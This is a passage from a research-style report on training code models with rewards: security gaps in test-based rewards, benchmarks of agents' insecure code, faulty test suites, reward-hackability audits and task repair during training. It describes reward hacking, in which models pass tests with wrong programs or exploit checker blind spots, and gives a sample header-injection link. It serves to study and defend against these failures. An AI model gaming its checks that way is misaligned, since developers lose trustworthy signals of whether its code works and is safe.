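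AceCoder's larger reward model did no better than chance on security. CodeScaler started from Skywork's model, so comparing their two rows shows roughly the effect of training on test results. Security accuracy fell by 1.7 points, or 17 pairs. The smaller versions of CodeScaler also scored lower on security than the Skywork models of the same size, by 2.6 and 4.0 points. Security accuracy didn't improve at any of these sizes, but the drops are small and the smaller versions also lost accuracy on correctness, so this is weak evidence that functional labels make a reward model less accurate on security.

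The correctness-only version of Themis still reached 75.6%, far above chance. Paul and colleagues suggest that improvements in other qualities often come with functional changes, so a reward model could learn something about security from correctness pairs. Adding pairs for the other qualities, including security, raised the figure by almost 18 points without any loss in correctness.

The team collected more than 350,000 pairs for training, many of them from merged code changes on GitHub. Classifiers picked out changes that seemed to serve one of the five qualities, and a change became a pair only if several language models assigned it the same purpose. During training, the prompt usually named the quality to judge. Naming the quality mattered less than the pairs themselves, since a version of the reward model trained without such prompts still scored 91.9% on security.

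This is good evidence that developers can repair the omission in the reward model. The paper doesn't report training a code model on Themis scores, so it doesn't show whether the repair carries over to the code model. The test is also close to the training data, because the team found most of the test's security pairs with the same method, though in different repositories and from later dates. Training would be a harder test than a fixed set of pairs, because it pushes a code model toward whatever scores well. When the team tried Themis on incorrect programs altered to fool a judge, the 8-billion-parameter version picked the correct program only 72% to 75% of the time. That test covered correctness, and the paper reports nothing comparable for security. SecCoderX, discussed later in this report, uses a detector trained for vulnerabilities alone.

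### What users keep

Users also express preferences when they keep, rewrite or discard an agent's code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users committed 59.4% of the code that agents produced, saving it to the project's history. Agents rewrote the rest, or users changed or deleted it.

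The team ran Semgrep, a static analyzer, on the project before and after each commit and counted the new warnings per 1,000 added lines.

| Who wrote the committed code | New warnings per 1,000 lines | Share of agent's code that users kept |
|---|---|---|
| Human only | 0.12 | – |
| Human and agent | 0.15 | 55.9% |
| Agent, at least 99% of lines | 0.47 | 65.0% |

Users kept the most agent code in the sessions with the highest rate of warnings. They may have checked the code less carefully, or the agent may have done what they wanted, and Baumann and colleagues caution against a causal reading. The scans covered only committed code, so they can't show whether users were more likely to discard the insecure parts. A third of the warnings were about build scripts that refer to outside components by a label that can later point to different code.

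Pull requests allow a more direct comparison because researchers can scan both the proposed changes that a project's maintainers merge and the ones they reject. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) did this for 675 agent-written requests that dealt with security. Adding up their counts for the five agents gives new Semgrep warnings in 51 of 354 merged requests (14.4%) and 29 of 219 rejected ones (13.2%). Maintainers merged 64% of the decided requests with new warnings and 61% of those without.

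Other factors predicted a merge much better than warnings did. Requests were more likely to be merged in projects that merge most of what they receive, and when the requester had a good record. Requests that included test code were less likely to be merged. The request with the most warnings, 109, was rejected, but there was no general tendency to reject requests with warnings.

*The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) likewise found little difference between merged and rejected requests among 4,762 that maintainers closed without comment. The test is weak because 98.5% of the requests left the number of warnings unchanged and nearly all came from one agent, OpenAI's Codex. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) used the Bandit scanner and found at least one security issue in 49 of 322 merged requests (about 15%), close to the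 share that Rabbi's team found.

Santos (2026) found in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* that maintainers merge security-related requests from agents less often than other requests and take longer to review them. So they seem to be more careful when a request is explicitly about security. The figures from Rabbi and colleagues come from such requests, and even with this extra care, maintainers did not separate requests with warnings from those without. However, Semgrep raises false alarms, and maintainers may have judged some of the warnings harmless.

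None of these studies trained a model on what users accept. If a developer used merges as labels, and merge rates were as similar as they were in these 573 decided requests, the reward model would learn almost nothing about security from them. A richer label would not necessarily help. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate each session's success from 0 to 100, and they suggest using the ratings to train reward models. The rating instructions have five headings, none of which is security: whether the agent met the user's goals, how the session ended, whether the agent worked efficiently, whether the code appears correct and complete, and how smoothly the interaction went. A commit counts as a strong positive sign.

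## SusVibes: how often working code from agents is insecure

The studies of commits and pull requests counted warnings from static analyzers, and some of those warnings may be false alarms. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead ran security tests on agents' code in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* Vibe coding means asking an agent for software in ordinary language and accepting the result with little review. The team's benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 requests for features in real Python projects. Human developers first wrote each feature with a vulnerability and later fixed it.

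### Turning an old vulnerability into a task

Zhao and colleagues began with more than 20,000 records of vulnerability fixes in open-source projects. They kept about 450 from Python projects where the fix also changed the tests, since those changes often include a test for the flaw. They turned each fix into a task as follows:

1. They restored the project to its state just before the fix, when the feature was still vulnerable.
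2. An agent deleted the feature.
3. A second agent wrote a request for the missing feature in the style of a GitHub issue. Its instructions told it not to mention security.
4. A third agent checked that the request justified every line of the repaired feature. If it didn't, the pipeline deleted a larger piece of code and wrote a new request.

The project's tests from before the fix became the functional tests, and the tests that came with the fix became the security tests. The team ran both sets on three versions of the project and kept a task only if the results came out like this:

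| Version of the project | Functional tests | Security tests |
|---|---|---|
| Feature deleted | Fail | Fail |
| Original, vulnerable feature | Pass | Fail |
| Repaired feature | Pass | Pass |

Because of this check, a functional reward would give full marks to the vulnerable human code in all 186 tasks.

The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solutions edit an average of 175 lines. Tasks have an average of 67 functional tests but only 3.5 security tests.

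A security test written for one particular fix may reject other secure solutions. Five software engineers therefore reviewed the security tests of the remaining 200 tasks. They found that 6.5% of the tests depended on details of the original fix, and that another 44% might reject some unusual but secure solutions. After they rewrote the tests where they could, 186 tasks remained.

### A redirect in buildbot

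One task comes from buildbot, a tool that automatically builds and tests software. The agent has to write the code that sends users to the right page after they log in or out. A web server does this by replying with a line that starts with "Location:" and gives the new address. Part of that address can come from the link the user clicked.

An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 wrote code that converts the address to bytes and puts it in the reply. This works for every ordinary address. But an attacker can send someone this link, in which `%0d%0a` stands for a line break:

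```
/auth/logout?redirect=/%0d%0aSet-Cookie:%20SESSION=attacker
```

The server's reply then contains two lines instead of one:

```
Location: /
Set-Cookie: SESSION=attacker
```

The second line makes the victim's browser store a session identifier that the attacker chose. If a more sensitive application on the same domain accepts that identifier, and the victim logs in there, the attacker can use it to act as the victim. As in the item lookup, the program treated a user's text as part of a command. Buildbot's developers fixed the flaw by cutting the address off at the first line break.

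Other flaws in the agents' code are harder to spot. In the web framework Django, the same model wrote a password check that returned immediately if an account had no usable password. The check gives the correct answer, but an attacker who times the replies can work out which usernames exist. A functional test would not normally measure response times.

### From the first scores to the newest

FuncPass is the share of tasks where an agent's solution passes the functional tests. SecPass is the share where it also passes the security tests. Dividing SecPass by FuncPass gives the share of working solutions that are also secure, or the secure share for short.

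Zhao and colleagues tested four models in three harnesses, the software that lets a model read and edit files and run commands. Claude Sonnet 4 in the SWE-agent harness had the highest FuncPass, 57.0%, but its SecPass was 11.8%. It solved 106 tasks, and 84 of those solutions (79%) were insecure. The highest SecPass was 12.9%, for Gemini 3 Pro in SWE-agent.

Those models are now old, and *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran newer ones on the same 186 tasks. Endor Labs, which sells tools for securing AI-written code, maintains a leaderboard based on SusVibes. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) explains that the company leaves out tasks whose security tests demand details an agent could hardly guess. The company also removes solutions that the agent copied from the project's history or the web, or recalled from training.

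| Model and harness | Tested by | FuncPass | SecPass | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B, mini-swe-agent | Wang and colleagues | 12.9% | 2.1% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent | Zhao and colleagues | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, mini-swe-agent | Wang and colleagues | 79.6% | 15.6% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mini-swe-agent | Wang and colleagues | 84.4% | 21.5% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | Endor Labs | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
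| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | Endor Labs | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | Endor Labs | 87.2% | 36.9% | 42% |

The two rows for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by 17 points in FuncPass, so small differences between testers' results mean little. Even so, the latest models clearly do better than those of 2025, though they still leave the flaw in more than half of their working solutions.

The newest result, from November 16, 2026, is harder to interpret. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* implies a secure share of 57%. But the company removed 63 of the model's solutions because the model had recalled the published fix from training, compared with 17 for Fable 5.1. The removals probably explain most of the drop in FuncPass, while SecPass did not change. They also mean that the secure share covers a different set of tasks.

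### Whether security improves with capability

A solution has to work before it can count as secure, so SecPass usually rises when a model simply solves more tasks:

$$\text{SecPass} = \text{FuncPass} \times \text{secure share}$$

In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol's SecPass is about ten times that of Qwen 3.5 4B. Most of the difference comes from FuncPass, which is 6.5 times as high, while the share of working solutions that are secure is only 1.6 times as high. The 1.6 figure is uncertain because Qwen produced only about 24 working solutions, of which about 4 were secure. The number of working but insecure solutions rose from about 20 with Qwen to 117 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who accepts every solution that passes the functional tests would therefore get far more vulnerabilities from GPT-5.6 Sol.

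Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* reports results for Anthropic's models in a single harness, Claude Code, so the models can be compared. The row for Opus 5 comes from Compagna's later post.

| Model | FuncPass | SecPass | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 22% |
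| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |

From Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6, FuncPass rose by 33 points and the secure share hardly moved. The secure share then tripled from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, while FuncPass fell slightly. The drop in FuncPass may not be real, since the company removed 38 of Opus 5's solutions. Still, the series is hard to reconcile with the idea that security simply follows from programming skill. A tie on the same leaderboard also counts against that idea. In the Cursor harness, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 both had a FuncPass of 84.9%, but GPT-5.5 had a SecPass of 24.0% and Opus 4.6 had 11.2%.

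That gap is much too large to be noise. When Endor Labs ran 20 of the tasks ten times, the standard deviation of SecPass between runs was about 3.4 points. Endor Labs recommends allowing 2 to 3 points of uncertainty for a score on the whole benchmark.

*Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) takes the nearly equal secure shares of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra as a sign that the difficulty lies in the problem itself. Two models are weak evidence for that. GPT-6 Astra did improve on GPT-5.6 Sol by 14.0 points in SecPass and 14.5 in FuncPass. Because these gains were nearly equal, the proportion of all tasks that ended in working but insecure code stayed at about 48%, even though the share of working code that was secure rose from 30% to 42%.

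The secure share is also an imperfect way to compare models, because each model's figure covers only the tasks it solved. Stronger models solve harder tasks, where secure code may be harder to write. Of Claude Sonnet 4's working solutions in SWE-agent, 20 of 87 were secure when the reference solution edited one file, compared with 2 of 19 when it edited more. Zhao and colleagues therefore also compared models on the tasks that all four had solved. On those tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest overall at producing working code, had the highest secure share at 30.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest, had the lowest at 18.3%.

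### Why the rate in ordinary work is probably lower

SusVibes includes only features that human developers once implemented insecurely. Much ordinary programming, such as renaming a setting or changing a page's layout, carries no such risk. Suppose, for illustration, that one task in twenty does, that an agent writes insecure code for 58% of those tasks, and that the rest of its code is secure. Only about 3% of its working solutions would then be insecure.

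SusVibes is also biased in the other direction, toward counting insecure solutions as secure. About 92% of the tasks carry a single CWE label, and the security tests check for the flaw that the project fixed, so a solution that passes them may still contain another vulnerability.

BaxBench, another widely used benchmark, has 392 tasks that each ask for the backend of a web application, the part that runs on the server. The tasks combine application scenarios with popular frameworks in six languages. After the functional tests, BaxBench runs expert-designed exploits against the application, covering 13 types of weakness. Its rates may differ from those of SusVibes because the model doesn't have to fit its code into a large existing project and the tasks weren't chosen based on past mistakes. But BaxBench isn't a sample of ordinary work either, since backends handle logins, files and databases,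 which attackers can target in many ways.

Other tests show how much results depend on the choice of tasks. The security company Veracode tracked more than 100 models for a year, and their security pass rate stayed at 56%, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%*. In *SecureVibeBench*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, the best agent produced correct and secure code on 23.8% of 105 C and C++ tasks. Checkmarx, which also sells security software, paid for a study of four models in which 24% to 36% of answers worked and avoided the targeted flaw. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports that 83% to 95% of the answers worked, up from 44% to 61% for earlier models.

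None of these figures says how often an agent's code is insecure in everyday use.

### Asking agents to be careful

The requests in SusVibes don't mention security, but in the main experiment Zhao and colleagues instructed every agent to follow good security practice and avoid common vulnerabilities. The agents scored low despite this reminder.

The team then tried two stronger prompts with Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent. One listed all the weakness types in the benchmark and instructed the agent to choose the relevant ones before writing any code. The other identified the type the task tested for, which a real user could rarely do.

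| Prompt | Working solutions | Secure solutions | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 106 (57.0%) | 22 (11.8%) | 21% |
| Agent chooses the risks | 93 (50.0%) | 27 (14.5%) | 29% |
| Prompt names the risk | 103 (55.4%) | 28 (15.1%) | 27% |

Choosing the risks first increased the number of secure solutions by five and reduced the number of working ones by 13. Some insecure solutions became secure, but some that had been correct and secure stopped working. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent may concentrate on security and overlook functional requirements or unusual inputs. The gains in SecPass are small enough that chance could explain much of them.

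Although most tasks have only one weakness type, the agent chose an average of 7.2 per task and still often missed the right one. Its choices covered 67% of the correct types among its secure solutions and 56% among its working but insecure ones, so spotting the risk seems to help a little. But even when the prompt named the risk, 73% of the working solutions were insecure, perhaps because the agent can't tell from a name such as "injection" where in a large project the danger lies.

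The loss of working code matters for training because GRPO pushes a model toward insecure code when adding protections makes it fail more tests. With pass rates like those in the table, a functional reward would average 0.50 for attempts that begin with a review of the risks and 0.57 for those that don't, so training would make the review less common. However, the figures come from one model under different prompts, and an agent trained to do such reviews might learn to do them without breaking the code.

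### Did rewards for passing tests cause this?

The scores show that capable agents write insecure code, but test-only rewards are only one of several possible causes.

One possible explanation is imitation. A human developer wrote the vulnerable version of every feature in SusVibes, and that version was public until the project fixed it. Models learn to program from public code, so even a model never trained with rewards might make the same mistakes. Public code also contains the fixes, so learning from it can help too, as Fable 5.2's recalled solutions show.

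Insecure code around the missing feature may also lead agents to write insecure code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Vechev, 2026) compared agents on the same kinds of task with secure and insecure surrounding code. In 96 tasks that added a backend application to a repository, insecure neighboring applications lowered the share of correct and secure solutions by 3.4% on average. In 20 pairs of tasks from C and C++ projects, the average gap was 35.4%. Prompting agents to be careful about security weakened the effect but did not remove it. SusVibes places agents in projects as they stood before the fix, so some agents may have found similar flaws nearby and copied them.

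When asked to explain their choices, the agents in Vechev's study said they had followed existing code in 76.5% of cases. In 69.9% of cases, they recognized the vulnerability they had introduced, so a failure to recognize vulnerabilities explains only some of the insecure code. Training that rewarded working code and ignored security could produce an agent that recognizes a flaw and leaves it in, but so could training to match a project's style.

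Prompts that don't mention security explain less of the problem than one might expect, because the agents had a general security reminder and still did badly when told the exact risk. The harness also matters, since Endor Labs measured a SecPass of 29% for Claude Fable 5 in Cursor, while Haynes gives 19.6% for the same model in Claude Code, a gap that differences in training can't explain.

Zhao and colleagues come closest to blaming training when they compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model wrote working code much more often, but a smaller share of its solutions to commonly solved tasks were secure (21.4% against 30.4%). They conclude that current post-training for reasoning greatly improves function but remains insufficient for security. This is a reasonable description of the two models but a weak explanation of the difference, because successive models can also differ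 in size, training text and other parts of their training.

A direct test would measure the share of a model's working solutions that are secure, train the model on functional rewards alone, and then measure the share again. It would have to compare only tasks the model solved both times, since training also lets the model solve harder tasks. If the share fell, the rewards would be a cause of the insecurity. If it stayed the same, the rewards would have failed to correct a habit from earlier training, as expected under GRPO when secure and insecure code pass equally often. None of the studies discussed so far makes this comparison.

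A security reward may be worth adding whatever causes the insecure code, and experiments that add one can also help separate the causes. REAL, covered in a later section, includes a model trained with only the functional part of the reward. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026) compares six versions of a reward that differ only in how they score security, using 164 tasks not used in training.

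## Faulty test suites: what models learn when wrong code is rewarded

Every automated check behind a security reward, whether an analyzer or a security test, makes mistakes. These mistakes tend to repeat. For example, a test suite that accepts a particular wrong program accepts it every time. Random mistakes would mostly cancel out over thousands of attempts.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards. A useful quantity in this literature is the difference between two acceptance rates:

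$$J = P(\text{accept} \mid \text{correct}) - P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong})$$

A perfect checker has a J of 1. One that accepts 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the errors are random, a lower J mostly slows learning. At zero, the model learns nothing from the reward, and below zero, training pushes it toward wrong programs. The effects of persistent errors are harder to predict. Gupta and Joshi conclude that they depend mostly on whether the model can find a mistake and reproduce it, not on how often the checker makes one.

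### Three tests or a hundred

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, from July 2026, reports an experiment on the persistent mistakes of a commonly used test suite. The researcher trained small models on 250 tasks from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python functions. MBPP has about three tests per task, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about a hundred automatically generated ones.

Five training runs used the original tests as the reward, and five used only the added tests. Everything else was the same, including the tasks, the random seeds and the 400 steps of GRPO with eight attempts per task. The researcher then scored both groups with the extended tests on 292 tasks that neither had trained on. Before collecting the data, the researcher preregistered the main measure and the standard for judging it. A loss of less than 1.5 percentage points from using the original tests would count as acceptable.

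For the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the loss was 0.20 points, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75. This null result is limited because training raised scores by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the new MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on the rest, which left little room for the two groups to differ. A loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the whole gain.

The original tests did inflate the training score, by 8.37 points. To find out where, the researcher had sampled 16 programs per task from each untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the added ones. These counts predicted well which tasks would reward such programs during training:

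| Model | Correlation between the prediction and training | Wrongly accepted programs that contained real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.80 | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 0.81 | 45.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.70 | 62.8% |

The last column comes from a check of why each rewarded program failed the added tests. For the Qwen model, only about half of the 2,821 programs were wrong. In most of the other cases, the added tests were at fault, for example because they rejected correct code or used inputs the task didn't allow.

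A small calculation suggests why rewarding wrong programs did so little damage. Suppose that three of eight attempts are correct, two are wrong but pass, and three are wrong and fail. All five passing attempts get the same GRPO advantage, +0.77, so training reinforces the two wrong ones as much as the correct ones. But the three failures get −1.29 each, so the average for all five wrong attempts is −0.46, and training still favors correct code overall.

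In 11.9% of the Qwen groups with at least one passing attempt, the added tests rejected every attempt that had passed. Even so, the share of rewarded programs that the added tests rejected did not grow during training. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong answer, and the researcher concludes that the weak tests selected existing errors and did not teach new ones. Runs of 800 steps with the other two models showed no growth either, although the Llama runs could easily have failed to detect it.

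The paper recommends checking a test suite with samples from the untrained model before spending money on training. Repairing the 18 worst suites would remove about half of the wrongly accepted programs. The paper also warns developers not to treat scores on training tasks as a measure of ability, because at this scale better tests made the scores more trustworthy but barely improved the model.

### When a persistent mistake does more damage

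Other experiments, with larger models and harder problems, found that better tests help. *CodeContests+* (2025) reports a benefit on LiveCodeBench for a 32-billion-parameter model that earned +1 for passing every test and −1 otherwise. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025) reports large improvements from tests that catch subtle bugs. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026), a trained model's LiveCodeBench score correlated with a measure of how well the test suite covered different kinds of faulty code. These studies differ from the MBPP experiment in too many ways to say which difference matters. On harder problems, though, weak tests have more faults to miss, such as the slow programs that Olmo 3's early tests accepted.

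A mistake in the checker can also ruin training altogether. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers and planted mistakes in the checker. In some runs, any answer that contained a chosen word earned the full reward. Gupta and Joshi report an accuracy of 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python".

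Models that learned to write "Certainly" still mostly worked through the sum, while those that learned to write "python" produced code and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a pattern's "conditional advantage", the average advantage a perfect checker would have given the answers that contain the pattern. If the pattern is common at the start and this average is negative, training tends to collapse. If the average is positive, accuracy tends to level off too early. Patterns that are rare and harmful usually disappear before the model learns them.

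Error rates alone would not have predicted these outcomes. In another test, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one. When the researchers made it accept near misses on only one side of the correct answer, it made fewer mistakes at first, but the models trained with it did worse.

Egashira and colleagues name static analyzers among the checkers that can make such systematic mistakes. Each MBPP mistake was tied to one task and its few tests. An analyzer applies the same rules to every task, so a model could raise its security score across all tasks by learning one habit that the analyzer doesn't detect. An empty program that passes the analyzer is an extreme case, since it also doesn't do the task.

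Using a perfect checker on one step in ten largely removed the early leveling-off, but preventing collapse required using it on half the steps. A developer might therefore combine a lightweight analyzer with occasional, more resource-intensive security tests, though this experiment didn't test that combination.

### How many training tasks accept a wrong fix

The MBPP tasks are single functions, but Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, looked for the same problem in real software projects. For each of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a language model tried to write patches that passed the tests without solving the task. Another model then wrote a script for each task that ran the passing patches and the developers' fix on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan counted a task as having the problem if any passing patch behaved differently from the developers' fix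 on any input.

| Attacking model | Any difference | Difference on an input the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing any of the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

Every row used the same tests. A test suite accepts a fixed set of wrong programs, but an audit counts a task only when the attacker finds one of them, so a stronger attacker gives a higher rate. In the top two rows, the attacker also saw the first 30 lines of the developers' fix, which a model in training would not see. The 32.0% figure is therefore closer to what a model like Sonnet 5.5 could find during training. A patch can also differ from the developers' fix and still be valid. The right-hand column is the stricter count.

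Comparing patches with the developers' fix also corrected an error in the audit. Its first version, in June 2026, gave 28.6% for Sonnet 4. On three of the 14 tasks behind that figure, the only passing patches that the audit had counted as wrong were actually the correct fix.

Repairs to the test suites also needed checking. Rajan had a language model write tests to block the wrong patches, and ran each test on the developers' fix. Of the 105 tests with a clear result, 65 failed on that fix, so they would have rejected correct code. In a run without this check, a language model classified seven of eight tasks as repaired, but running the new tests confirmed only one. Rajan now counts a repair only if the new test passes on the developers' fix and fails on the wrong patch.

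Rajan also examined examples that developers had already used for training. SWE-smith fine-tuned a coding agent on 5,016 recorded attempts, all of which had passed their tests, and released them. In a sample of 873, a model reviewer judged 60 of the fixes (6.9%) wrong. The rate was 5.4% in a similar sample from R2E-Gym, one of the collections that supplied tasks for Nemotron-Cascade 2. No person checked these verdicts, and a second model judged more of the SWE-smith fixes wrong.

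Some of the wrong fixes weakened security. One removed the HTTPS and signature checks from a service that issues login tokens. Another sent a cookie to every subdomain of a site even when a setting should have prevented it. A model fine-tuned on these examples would learn the mistakes too. Rajan has since confirmed 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data and produced verified tests against 290 of them.

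### Repairing the tests during training

An audit before training can miss shortcuts that a model discovers only later. In Lu, Mao and colleagues' *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026), a team at the Chinese company Tencent describes a system that repairs tasks while training continues. When an attempt passes but its execution looks suspicious, it keeps its reward, and a separate model proposes a change to the task's tests or surrounding files. The system adopts the change for later steps only if three conditions hold:

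1. The task description and existing checks stay intact.
2. The suspicious attempt now fails.
3. The reference solution and earlier honest solutions still pass.

These conditions also handle false alarms. If the suspicious attempt was correct, a repair that blocks it should also block the reference solution, so the system rejects the repair. This happened in all 448 false alarms the team examined.

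The team compared this with two other responses to the same detector. Hacking here means passing the visible tests with a wrong program. The last column gives the share of 120 new tasks that the model solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Response to a suspicious attempt | Hacking during training | New tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Give it no reward | 0.14% | 38.3% |
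| Leave it out of the update | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair the task | 0.06% | 46.7% |

All three responses nearly eliminated hacking, so the main advantage of repair was a more capable model. Withholding the reward penalized more than ten times as many valid solutions as hacks. A security reward that withholds points after every analyzer warning could also penalize many valid solutions.

Lu and colleagues first fine-tuned their 4-billion-parameter model on 3,000 examples of hacking and 8,000 honest examples to make sure there was hacking to prevent, so the 36.9% figure is not an estimate for ordinary models.

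A separate experiment, closer to the MBPP one, used 32 tasks whose only known weakness was having just two or three test cases. The system generated extra inputs from the task description and compared the passing programs on them. When the programs disagreed, it wrote new tests, using the reference solution for the right answers. Hacking fell from 22.3% to 2.1%.

### Proofs as rewards

Adding tests still leaves some inputs untried. A program verifier instead tries to prove that, for every possible input, a program meets a specification, which is a formal statement of what the program must guarantee. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a project by UC Berkeley and Amazon Web Services (AWS), used such a verifier to provide the reward.

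The verifier breaks the specification into smaller claims, called proof obligations. Rewarding only complete proofs would give most early attempts the same zero, so the team gives partial credit. For each category c of obligation, such as final results or array bounds, N_c is the number the task requires and e_c the number of failures:

$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c r_c}{\sum_c w_c}, \qquad r_c = \frac{\max(0,\,N_c - e_c)}{N_c}$$

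Suppose obligations about a program's results form a category with weight 1, and those about array bounds form a category with weight 0.5. A program that meets one of two obligations in the first category and three of four in the second scores (0.5 + 0.375) / 1.5, or about 0.58. The team fixes N_c, the number of obligations in each category, before the model starts, so the model can't raise its score by adding easy claims.

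A complete, honest proof earns a bonus of 2. If the model changes the specification, it loses 1 point and the bonus. If it tells the verifier to assume something it should have proved, it loses 3 points. An honest partial proof scores between 0 and 1, so it always scores at least as high as a dishonest complete one.

A 35-billion-parameter model wrote fully proved programs for 66.1% of new DafnyBench tasks before training with this reward and 93.5% after. A reward for complete proofs alone raised the share to 71.0%. On SWE-Proof, which is based on real Python issues, the share rose from 56.3% to 100%. These figures slightly overstate the model's performance because the team reported the saved version that did best on the test tasks.

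When the model also had to fix the actual project, the share of issues it resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. The proof covers a separate program that models the required behavior, while ordinary tests, which also contributed to the reward in this experiment, check the patch itself. A patch could therefore introduce a vulnerability even when the proof is valid.

### A weak test and a missing requirement

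A test is weak if it accepts code that fails to do what the test was meant to check. For example, three test cases may not reveal that a sorting function mishandles repeated numbers, though a hundred probably will. A functional test suite can accept a vulnerable program without being weak in this sense. If the request was to look up items by name and the suite checks that thoroughly, it does what its writer intended.

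More tests of the same kind don't help with a requirement that nobody wrote down. In SusVibes, the original vulnerable code passed every functional test. However well a functional suite catches ordinary bugs, its J as a security check is zero if secure and insecure programs pass equally often. MBPP's three tests served their purpose much better, because they rejected many of the incorrect programs.

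Gupta and Joshi similarly distinguish two problems with rewards from language-model judges: the judge may misapply its criteria, or the criteria themselves may be wrong. A better judge fixes only the first problem. The quality filter in *The Verification Horizon* has the same limit. It uses a model to judge whether each task's instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. A task could pass both checks even if its instructions never mention security and its tests never check for it.

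The repair methods also depend on a trusted solution. If the reference solution for the item lookup joins strings, it will fail a new test that uses wiley's input. Rajan's check and the Tencent system would then reject the test, as would the filters in Olmo 3 and AceCoder.

Proofs can go further, because some vulnerabilities are also ordinary errors on unusual inputs. Suppose the specification says that every returned row must match the given owner and item name. The joined lookup breaks this rule on wiley's input, so a verifier with an accurate model of the database would reject it, even if whoever wrote the specification had never heard of SQL injection. But the Django password check that leaks usernames through its response time always returns the correct answer, so a specification that covers only answers would accept it. The specification would also have to require that response times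 not depend on whether an account exists.

Even when developers add security requirements, the tests for them can be weak. A test that tries only wiley's input would accept a filter that blocks only that string. The FALCON experiments discussed later show that a security reward can rise without the code becoming safer.

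## REAL: adding a static analyzer to the reward

A static analyzer can check a program even if nobody has written a security test for the task, so it is an obvious candidate for a security reward. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (May 2025), Yao, Wang and colleagues combined an analyzer with ordinary unit tests in a method they call REAL. They presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference.

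### Following untrusted input

Yao and colleagues found CodeQL "unexpectedly ineffective" on their tasks, so they wrote their own detector, which covers 18 types of weakness. Most of its checks look for a path from a source, where untrusted input enters the program, to a sink, an operation where that input could do harm. For SQL injection, the detector works as follows:

1. It rewrites the program so that each variable receives a value only once. If the original changes `name` three times, the rewritten version has three variables, so it is clear which value reaches which line.
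2. It marks user inputs as sources and database calls as sinks.
3. It follows the data along the paths the program could take. If input reaches a sink without a recognized safeguard, it reports a vulnerability.

In the item lookup, `owner` and `name` are sources and `cur.execute` is a sink. The detector would flag the version that joins these values into the query string, and it treats bound parameters as a safeguard.

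Yao and colleagues designed the detector to catch more vulnerabilities, accepting more false alarms. Most commercial and open-source analyzers are designed to avoid false alarms, because developers stop reading warnings that are often wrong. The detector's false alarms can lower the reward of a secure program, but they also favor code that is easy to check. For example, code that escapes quotation marks with a custom function might be safe and still get flagged, while code that uses bound parameters would pass.

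This method works less well for some of the 18 weaknesses. Missing authorization, for example, is the absence of a check, and *SPLASH* (2026) points out that a missing check often leaves no pattern for an analyzer's rule to match.

### A tie between useless and vulnerable code

The reward combines a quality score from the detector with a functional score from the tests. For a program that passes k of n tests, the scores are

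$$r_{\text{quality}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the detector flags nothing} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_{\text{function}} = \frac{k}{n}$$

and the reward is

$$R = \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{function}}$$

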